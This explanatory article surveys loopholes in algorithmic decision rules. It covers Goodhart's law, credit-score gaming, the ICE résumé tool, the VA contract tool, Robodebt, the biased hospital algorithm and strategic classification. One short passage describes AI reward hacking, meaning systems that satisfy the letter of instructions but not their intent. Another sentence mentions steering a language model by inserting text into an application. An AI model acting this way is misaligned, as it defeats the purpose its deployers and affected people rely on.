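# Loopholes in Algorithmic Decision-Making: How They Arise, How They Are Exploited and How They Are Closed

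## What a decision rule is and how it comes to have loopholes

Banks, employers, insurers, hospitals and public agencies now use computer procedures to make, or help make, many of their decisions about people. A *decision rule* is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision, or into a number on which someone bases a decision. Some decision rules are a few lines that an official wrote by hand, such as "refuse the loan if debt payments exceed 40% of income". Others are statistical models fitted to thousands or millions of past cases. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the rule, and the *decision subject* is the person or firm the decision is about.

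A rule has a *loophole* when a case meets the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Tax codes and contracts have loopholes too, but a computer applies a rule's wording every time, very quickly, and usually with nobody there to point out a case that looks odd.

### A loan score, step by step

A bank that lends to consumers wants to know whether each applicant will repay, which is its *target*. It cannot observe the target when the applicant applies, so it uses *proxies*, which are measurable quantities that went together with repayment in the past, such as how many years the applicant has paid bills on time. The rule combines one or more proxies into a single number, the *score*, and the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, the *threshold*.

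Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, give the simplest version of such a rule. An applicant has a characteristic *x*, here the years of on-time payment. The score is *z = a + bx*, where *a* and *b* are estimated from past borrowers, and a curve *F* converts the score into a probability of repayment, *F(z)*. Their lender uses that probability to set an interest rate. Comparing it with a threshold is a cruder way to use it.

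For example, suppose *a* = −2, *b* = 0.5 and *F* is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a standard choice. An applicant with six good years has a score of 1 and a 73% probability of repaying, and one with eight has a score of 2 and an 88% probability. A bank that requires a probability of at least 80% approves the second applicant and refuses the first.

The bank will make two kinds of mistake: approving someone who then defaults (a *false positive*) and refusing someone who would have repaid (a *false negative*). "Positive" here means approval; in fraud detection, it means being flagged. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. The bank discovers false positives when the payments stop, but it rarely discovers false negatives, because the people it refused had no loan to repay.

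A loophole differs from an ordinary mistake of this sort. Of a hundred borrowers who each have an 88% chance of repaying, about twelve will default, and the bank accepted that when it chose its threshold. With a loophole, the applicant's data meet the terms of the rule for a reason unrelated to their purpose.

### Letter and purpose

In Gamba and Hennessy's model the lender never observes the true *x*, only a reported value that may be higher. Suppose the applicant with six good years finds a way to show eight. The bank's computer reads eight, calculates 88% and approves the loan, while the real chance of repayment is still 73%. (Had the applicant spent two more years paying bills on time, the score would have risen just as much, but the chance of repayment would, on the model, have risen with it.)

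American credit scores contain a loophole of almost exactly this form. The holder of a credit card can add an "authorized user", someone who may spend on the account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve study, report that a federal regulation obliges lenders who evaluate an applicant's credit history to consider accounts on which the applicant is an authorized user through a spouse. But card issuers generally report all authorized users to the credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records, without marking which are spouses. The people who build scores therefore cannot tell spouses from other users and, according to Avery and colleagues, are effectively forced to treat all such accounts alike. By the time of the journal version, Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*,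 a business had developed in which consumers paid to join established accounts and so acquire a payment history that was not theirs.

Each part of this arrangement is defensible on its own. The regulation protects spouses, the issuers report what they know, and people with a long record of on-time payment are more likely to repay.

The case also shows why it helps to distinguish accidental failures from deliberate exploitation. A parent who adds a teenager to a card may only want the child to be able to pay in an emergency, while a stranger who buys a place on the same card wants a higher credit score, yet the two entries can look identical in the file. According to research reported by Money, a personal-finance outlet, borrowed histories raise young people's scores by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they have been authorized users, and "systematically inflate credit scores relative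 to true credit quality". About 16% of 21-year-olds are now authorized users, nearly double the share in 2010. Presumably most of them are not cheating anyone. But the lender's error is the same size either way, and a penalty for cheating would do nothing about the innocent cases. Exploitation can also grow as fast as word of the trick spreads, whereas the number of accidental cases depends on how often they arise in ordinary life.

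Software can also exploit loopholes. An AI system that scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture is usually said to be *reward hacking*. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a collection of cases in which AI systems followed the letter of their instructions but not the intent.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind many loopholes is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who came to it through monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that around 1970 he and a colleague at the Bank of England found a quite stable relation between the amount of money people held and their incomes and interest rates. The Bank adopted a broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge. It also used the result to argue for lifting direct limits on bank lending, because if the relation held, interest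 rates alone could control the amount of money.

The relation broke down within a couple of years. Banks, now free to compete, offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again, which raised the figure the Bank was watching. Critics blamed lax policy instead. A narrower measure, which the Bank had not made its main gauge, went on behaving normally. Goodhart saw the same pattern abroad. In most developed countries, the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He put this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975. Goodhart's law is usually worded as the claim that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

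*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from a later and catchier version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the proxy, the number that people aim at, rather than what the deployer wants to know.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make the regularity collapse, and all of them can affect the bank.

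- *Regressional.* A proxy equals the target plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Some applicants with spotless records are careful people, and some have merely had a few easy years. With an inexact measure nobody can avoid this.
- *Extremal.* A relation learned in the ordinary range may fail outside it. On-time payment by people with three or four accounts may say little about someone who has forty.
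- *Causal.* The deployer acts on the proxy and breaks its link with the target. Imagine that the bank notices that customers with savings accounts repay more often, and opens a savings account for every applicant. The number of accounts goes up and repayment stays where it was.
- *Adversarial.* Other people have goals of their own and act on the proxy to reach them, as the buyers of authorized-user places do.

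Only the adversarial mechanism needs anyone with designs on the rule. The other three produce loopholes by accident.

None of the four depends on whether a person or a program wrote the rule, and Manheim and Garrabrant apply them both to algorithmic systems and to human institutions that use metrics to guide decisions. The official who writes the 40% limit knows from experience that heavily indebted people default more. The fitted model relies on regularities of the same kind, estimated from data. In both cases, the deployer decides who gets a loan using a relation that held before anyone used it for that purpose.

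Builders test learned rules on cases held back from the fitting, but this does not detect the error that arises when people gain a reason to alter what the rule measures. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by Goodhart himself, applies his law to learned rules, including those used in consumer credit scoring. It studies a model fitted to clean data, from people who had no reason to alter anything, and then applied to people who do. The held-back cases come from the same clean data as the rest. According to the abstract in London Business School's repository, standard cross-validation, which fits on one part of the data and tests on another, fails to detect the resulting error. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, expressed a similar worry about lending in practice. Quoted in Gamba and Hennessy, he feared that borrowers intent on raising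 their scores were "mucking with their relationship to the underlying credit risk".

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the damage varies a good deal. In Gamba and Hennessy's analysis, the estimated relation shifts only if the input carried real information about repayment to begin with. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the gap between proxy and target, and in particular on how often that gap is very large. In their *weak* form of the law, pushing the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, and in the *strong* form it becomes harmful. Long-tailed gaps, which are mostly small but occasionally enormous, make the law more likely to hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a *benign* form, in which the proxy gradually stops carrying information about the goal, yet the goal still reaches its maximum. Every rule uses a proxy, so that alone is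 no objection to a rule, but the deployer needs to know how the proxy fails in the worst cases.

### What large volumes of data change

Goodhart's law would hold for a village moneylender. Large volumes of data add difficulties that the moneylender never had.

There are more possible cases than anyone can examine. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion, and some online lenders use thousands of inputs. A lender that received 20 million applications a year would see fewer than 2% of the thirty-input combinations in that year, even if no two applicants were alike. The rule still produces a decision for every combination, including those no one has examined.

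A rule that decides many cases will often meet rare ones. If a rule decides 20 million cases a year and errs on a combination of inputs that occurs in 1 case in 50,000, it will make 400 wrong decisions a year. A loan officer who handled 2,000 files a year would see that combination about once in 25 years. Testing would probably miss the error, because a random sample of 10,000 past cases has roughly an 82% chance of containing no example, and 400 errors lower the rule's overall accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points.

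Now suppose that someone discovers the combination and 0.5% of applicants learn to copy it. The number of such cases rises to 100,000 a year, 250 times as many as before, even though the rule hasn't changed. (Some of the copiers would have qualified anyway, so at most 100,000 of the decisions are wrong.) The jump is possible because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same data each time, so a trick that works once will work until somebody changes the rule. Loan officers, by contrast, differ in their habits and get suspicious when they keep hearing the same story. The deployer can notice the combination much more easily once it has gone from 1 case in 50,000 to 1 in 200, but only if someone is looking.

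How many people copy a trick depends partly on how much effort it takes. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* contrasts two inputs that lenders can draw from an applicant's digital records. A borrower may have to change real habits to improve a history of utility payments, but only has to use a different phone to change the device type recorded on the application.

### One product, many deployers

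A trick works in even more places when many deployers rely on the same product. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that few organisations have the resources to build their own decision rule, and that US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) finds that a few major vendors dominate the résumé-screening market. In consumer credit, most lenders consult one of a small number of commercial scores, so a borrowed card history can help an applicant at many banks.

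The shared product is then a common point of failure. In March 2022, a coding error led Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, to supply inaccurate scores to lenders and others, according to a consent order by the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2025). The CFPB describes the cause as "test code" that Equifax had introduced into a live scoring server. A press release from the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), puts the number of consumers with wrong scores in the hundreds of thousands. This was a malfunction and not a loophole, since the scoring model did not run as its designers intended. But a loophole in a shared score would reach lenders in the same way, however carefully they had checked their own systems.

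Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and nobody games it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when a group of decision-makers all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone than the alternatives. Roughly, two employers who judge candidates independently make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate the other overlooks, but if they use the same ranking they overlook the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* proposes a related hypothesis, that the more components deployed systems share, the more often the same people will be rejected everywhere. It concedes that vendors may customise a product for each client and that clients may weigh other information, both of which would weaken the effect.

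People disagree about how much to worry about this. Some critics would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a sector. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses this proposal while weighing three objections to shared algorithms, and notes that some of the research behind the worries also finds benefits. Sharing has a clear benefit for closing loopholes, because a vendor who repairs a shared product closes the gap for every client at once. How quickly loopholes are found and repaired therefore matters more than whether the algorithm is shared.

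### Four routes to a loophole

Loopholes in decision rules arise in four main ways. The proxy may be poor, so that the rule measures something other than the target from the start. Decision subjects may adapt to the rule by changing the data it uses without changing the target. If a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) processes the applications, someone may insert a sentence in a document to steer its decision. Several rules may also respond to one another and together produce a result that none of their deployers wanted.

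## Rules that measure the wrong thing

In each of the four cases below, a rule produced decisions that defeated its purpose, even though the people subject to it did nothing to trick it. The cases range from a single misread word to an algorithm that predicted its proxy accurately but still caused harm.

### One word on a résumé

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, had to hire 10,000 recruits by the end of 2025. Recruits with law enforcement experience could take a four-week online course. Everyone else had to attend an eight-week course in person at a federal training centre in Georgia, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. ICE used an AI tool to scan résumés and pick out the applicants with experience.

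Two law-enforcement officials, speaking anonymously, told NBC News in January 2026 that the tool chose people for the short course because the word "officer" appeared on their résumés. It therefore selected compliance officers, who check that a company follows regulations, and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The officials said it put most of the new applicants in the experienced group, though many had never worked for a police force. The AI Incident Database's *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) reproduces the NBC article.

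A proxy that works in one group can be nearly useless in another. The word "officer" may be a fair sign of police work in the general population, but it is a bad one among people applying to become officers, since many of them will name the job they want.

The officials said that ICE discovered the mistake in the autumn, began to check résumés by hand and had to bring recruits back for the full course. They also said that field offices train new officers further before sending them out, so the recruits had probably not gone onto the street with only the online course. The evidence is thin. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, did not respond to NBC News, and Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* notes that the number of recruits affected is unknown. The officials also did not make clear whether the tool was a plain keyword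 search or a language model that behaved like one.

If the account is right, checking just twenty résumés would have caught the error. Suppose a third of the people in the experienced group had no police background. The chance that twenty résumés drawn at random from that group would include none from these people is about 0.03%.

### The first few pages of a contract

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, built a tool to sort them for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then ran. He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained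 the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and showed both to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing.

The tool passed the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to a language model made by OpenAI. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. On a second pass, it judged from the same text whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. He instructed the model in writing to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that the department's own staff could easily perform. Lavingia then gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top.

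The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values add up to more than $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by price should have noticed the repeated amount. The correct amounts were available in a public database.

One of the flagged contracts paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model had extracted nothing from the opening pages and had marked every field "not found". It still flagged the contract for lacking evidence of "direct clinical support". But ProPublica points out in its analysis of the instructions that the contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

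Cutting these contracts short removes most of the detail, because the opening pages contain little more than summary information. As a result, the model can flag contracts wrongly or miss ones it should flag. Lavingia's instructions also told the model to flag contracts connected with diversity programmes, but it flagged very few for that reason, and purchasing experts said such details seldom appear in the first few pages.

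The model would have flagged the contracts for internet service even if it had read every page. It correctly identified what one of them was for, but flagged it because an internet connection is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". The fault was in the criterion, which used direct patient care as a proxy for what the department needs. Hospitals also need many things that are not part of direct patient care.

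The way DOGE revised the instructions made this worse. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by an earlier error dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have corrected for contracts the tool had flagged wrongly, so each revision could only push it towards flagging more.

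It is hard to establish how much damage the tool did. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, but this does not prove that the flags caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the department ended it, that VA staff corrected the wrong values, and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA also described several rounds of review by its own experts. But a review would catch few mistakes under the conditions reported from earlier rounds, before Lavingia arrived. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

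The VA defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and would not say whether it would keep using the tool. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. In their letter, which the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs published, they suggested the use of AI as one subject for review.

### A yearly income spread over fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did far more harm. It used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division.

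Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. As the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains, recipients report their income every two weeks, and once it passes a threshold the payment falls as income rises. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had reported too little. It could not observe their true fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held the totals that employers had declared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, sets out the procedure:

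1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, it compared this average with the income the person had reported.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not do so, it demanded repayment.

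Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. Their income for the year is A$26,000, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Under an invented but typical income test, the full payment is A$550 a fortnight, and each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
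|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$100 | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

This person reported everything correctly and received the right amount, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The scheme added a 10% penalty to debts, which brings the bill to A$6,435. The averaged figures also imply that the person could have claimed A$100 in each working fortnight, but the department was looking only for overpayments.

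Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had almost this pattern of income. She worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then stopped to study on a student benefit. Her debt came from averaging her wages over all twelve months.

Employers could state a shorter period of work, and the department then averaged over that period. If the employer in the example had named the right 13 fortnights, the calculation would have produced no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year, so the department often averaged over all twelve months, even for someone who had worked only a few.

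The assumption of steady income was false for nearly all benefit recipients who had income. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed official data for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among these recipients, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$200 a fortnight.

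### How a reason to look became proof of a debt

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, and a discrepancy was a sensible reason to open a file. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer when it had paid the wages.

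Under Robodebt, the same discrepancy was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff involvement. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former recipients had moved and never received the letter. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 trials, so the department could have expected averaging, nominally the fallback, to become the usual method. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

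The predicted savings depended on a similar mistake. The department seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies meant a comparable number of unpaid debts. But its officers had already examined the most promising 20,000 or so files for each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money. This was the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because a discrepancy was a strong sign of debt in the files they had picked but a much weaker one in the rest.

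The software also had ordinary faults, such as sometimes counting earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. Fixing these faults would not have removed the false debts caused by averaging.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which required the department to consider income in the fortnight when a person earned or received it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

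The public noticed soon after September 2016, when the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December, newspapers and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced the errors. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against the critics.

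Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also found that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department applied each ruling only to the individual case, so the next person with the same pattern of income could expect the same wrong answer. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finally concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November.

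The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme was flawed from the outset, broke social security law and often produced inaccurate results. Some recipients did owe money, but the department could not tell them clearly how much or why. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It did not refer the two it found corrupt for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

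Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants appealed after new evidence emerged from the Royal Commission. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7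 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the departments to document the assumptions behind such measures, and it asked the government to make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts. Either step would have exposed the division by 26.

### Health costs as a measure of illness

The best-known study of a poor proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., *Science*, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose which patients with complicated illnesses would get additional nurses and appointments, in the hope of preventing emergencies. The target was how much a patient needed help, and the proxy was how much the patient's care would cost in the following year.

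The algorithm predicted that cost from insurance records, including a patient's age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% entered the programme automatically, while doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, data that outside researchers rarely get. They could therefore measure health separately from cost, by counting each patient's active chronic illnesses and checking test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. They then compared Black and White patients with the same score.

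At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, about 4.8 compared with 3.8. This gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients' care, about $1,800 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The reasons probably include poorer access to doctors and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm treated care that patients had never received as care they did not need. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at the threshold, the share of automatic entrants who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

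To test whether the proxy was responsible, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. This is stronger evidence than in the other three cases because the comparison isolates the effect of the proxy.

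The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and also found that Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut this excess by 84%. The new measure is still a proxy. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so a count of diagnoses may also understate their needs, though the test results partly protect against this.

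### What it would have taken to see each error

Anyone who read a compliance officer's résumé could have spotted ICE's mistake. Spotting the problem with the ceiling lifts required reading the whole contract. The false debts were harder to detect from inside the system, because a yearly total of A$26,000 looks the same whether someone earned it steadily or in six months. The recipient knew which it was, and so did anyone with the payslips. Finding the bias in the hospital algorithm took data on thousands of patients and a separate measure of health, because the bias did not show in any one patient's file.

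These failures therefore need different repairs. A better language model might well have distinguished a compliance officer from a police officer. It could also have read whole contracts, but it would still have needed a better account of what a hospital requires. No software improvement could have recovered fortnightly earnings from a yearly total in Robodebt, so the department needed other data or a person to ask. A model that predicted health costs more precisely would only have reproduced the gap in spending more closely.

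Three of the rules also treated missing information as a fact about the case, a flaw that is easy to check for. One classed a contract as dispensable if its opening pages did not mention patient care, another treated a debt as real if no payslip arrived, and the third classed patients as well if their bills were low. In each case, information was most often missing where the rule could do the most harm, among obscure support services, people who had moved house and patients who had trouble getting to a doctor. Having a person review such cases would have cost money, and in Robodebt it would have removed most of the expected savings.

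### Why average accuracy hides these errors

Deployers who check a rule usually start with its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. A rule can have any of these errors and still be highly accurate.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to ICE. Six hundred are former police officers, and all of them have the word "officer" on their résumés. So do 60 of the other 400. A rule that treats everyone with the word as a former officer makes 60 mistakes, so it is 94% accurate. But all 60 people it gets wrong need the long course, and 15% of the group that needs it would miss it. The rule's accuracy also depends on who applies. If a hiring drive brings in 200 former officers and 800 other people, and half of those 800 use the word "officer" to name the job they hope to get, the same rule is only 60% accurate.

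Accuracy is a misleading measure for the VA contract tool because most contracts are easy to classify. Suppose the tool had reviewed all 76,000 contracts, half of its 2,000 flags were wrong, and it made no other mistakes. Its accuracy would be 98.7%. A tool that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy, because it would miss the 1,000 contracts that deserved a flag and get the rest right. The useful figure is the share of flags that are correct, which is 50% in this example.

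Averaging a yearly income across fortnights produces errors that cancel out over the year, whatever the pattern of earnings. In the worked example, the average is A$1,000 too low in every working fortnight and A$1,000 too high in every fortnight on benefit. But the department raised debts only for fortnights on benefit. People tend to earn least in those fortnights, so the average is usually higher than what they actually earned.

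Splitting the results by group would have exposed the problem in these three cases, but with the hospital algorithm it could still mislead. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so a deployer who compared predicted with actual costs separately for each race would have found little wrong. The deployer would have been checking the predictions against cost, the same proxy the algorithm predicted.

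## How people adapt to a rule, and how a rule can allow for it

Nobody in those four cases changed their data to suit the rule, but some people will once they know what a rule rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the study of such rules its name and its usual mathematical form. It opens with an example from university admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so counting the books would help an admissions office predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the count could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

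### A game in two moves

The deployer moves first and publishes a rule *f*. Each decision subject then decides what data to submit. A subject whose true data are *x* picks the altered data *x'* that maximise

*f(x') − c(x, x')*

The term *f(x')* is 1 if the rule accepts the altered data and 0 if it refuses them, so acceptance is worth 1 to the subject. The term *c(x, x')* is the cost of turning *x* into *x'*, in money, effort or risk, on the same scale. Leaving the data alone costs nothing. People therefore alter their data only when this turns a refusal into an acceptance for less than the acceptance is worth, and they make the cheapest change that works. (Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1, so in their version acceptance is worth 2.)

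The deployer wants its decision on the altered data to match the one that would be correct for the true data. Before publishing a rule, it can work out how people would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that would make the fewest mistakes after they respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it.

Suppose that a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of 600 or more. It has 200 applicants, one at each score from 500 to 699, so 100 of them qualify. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and each point of gaming costs 0.02. A climb of 50 points costs exactly 1, and nobody will climb further. (Assume that people who would just break even make the climb. Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, which shifts the figures below by a point.)

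If the bank publishes a threshold of 600, the 50 applicants with true scores from 550 to 599 all raise their scores to 600. The bank then approves 150 people, a third of them unqualified.

### Raising the threshold, and who pays

The bank can undo the damage by raising the threshold to 650. An applicant at 599 would now have to gain 51 points, at a cost of 1.02, and so gives up. An applicant at 600 can still just reach the threshold, so the bank approves exactly the 100 people it wanted.

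But the 50 qualified applicants with scores from 600 to 649 now have to raise their scores too. The one at 649 spends 0.02, and the one at 600 spends the full value of the loan. Together they spend 25.5, about half of what approval is worth to them. Under the lower threshold, unqualified applicants spent the same amount and got loans they should not have had. The higher threshold shifts the expense to people who would have got their loans without spending anything if no one had gamed the rule. The bank's accounts don't show this spending, so a bank that looks only at accuracy will consider the new threshold perfect.

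Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call this expense the *cost of strategy*. They define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus this cost, so the measure counts the harm to qualified applicants as well as the deployer's mistakes.

### When gaming costs some people more

Suppose two groups have the same spread of true scores. Gaining a point takes 0.02 units of effort in group A and 0.04 in group B, perhaps because people in group B have less spare time or nobody to advise them. People in group B can therefore raise their scores by only 25 points.

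With a threshold of 650, the bank approves every qualified member of group A but refuses the 25 qualified members of group B who score from 600 to 624. Members of group B who do raise their scores pay twice as much per point as members of group A. With a threshold of 625, every qualified member of group B gets a loan, but so do 25 unqualified members of group A. Any threshold in between results in 25 mistakes, divided between the groups.

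If the groups differ in size, the most accurate single threshold is the one that suits the larger group. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a wide range of costs, the minority gets less accurate decisions whether gaming costs it more or less than it costs the majority. They call both outcomes a disadvantage, which is debatable. In the bank example, a minority for whom gaming costs more loses loans it deserves, while one for whom it costs less gains loans it doesn't deserve.

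With separate thresholds of 650 and 625, the bank would select correctly in both groups. The higher cost would even help group B, because its qualified members would spend 13 in total, compared with 25.5 in group A. But the law may forbid the bank from treating the groups differently, or the bank may not know who belongs to which group.

A subsidy meant to help the group with the higher costs can sometimes leave it worse off, a result that Braverman and Garg attribute to Hu and colleagues (2019). The bank example suggests one way this could happen. If a subsidy halves group B's cost to 0.02 a point, the bank has to raise that group's threshold from 625 to 650 to keep out the unqualified. The qualified members of group B then spend 25.5 in total instead of 13, because more of them have to raise their scores, and by more points.

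### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every change in the data as gaming. An applicant with a true score of 590 might pay off a debt, become more likely to repay a new loan and reach 640. In their model this applicant still counts as a 590, and with a threshold of 650 the bank turns away a borrower it would now want.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, distinguish faking from improving by giving each applicant a real quality and a declared one. Faking raises only the declared quality, while improving raises both but costs more. If the lender cannot tell the difference, both lead to the same approval, so a sensible applicant fakes.

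A deployer can alter that choice through the inputs it uses. The number of books in a home is correlated with success at school partly because parents who own books tend to read to their children, and buying more books does not by itself make parents do so. Debt payments, however, reduce the money available to repay a new loan, so someone who pays off an existing debt is better able to repay the new one. When a rule uses only causes of the target, people improve their scores by changing something that also changes the target, so the rule rewards improvement.

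This works only if the record of the cause is accurate. A borrower who pays off a credit card with an unrecorded loan from a cousin has changed the file but still owes the money. It is also hard to know which inputs are causes. Past data show which inputs correlate with repayment, but establishing that changing an input would change repayment generally requires an experiment or outside knowledge of how people come to default. A deployer that drops every input that is merely a symptom also loses information that was accurate for everyone who did not game it.

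Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement also depends on what the rule is meant to measure. A tutor who teaches mathematics raises a student's entrance test score and prepares them better for university, while one who teaches test tricks raises only the score.

### Retraining on altered data

A bank that doesn't know how hard its rule is to game may refit the rule whenever new repayment records come in, but the rule has already shaped those records. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the data they are about.

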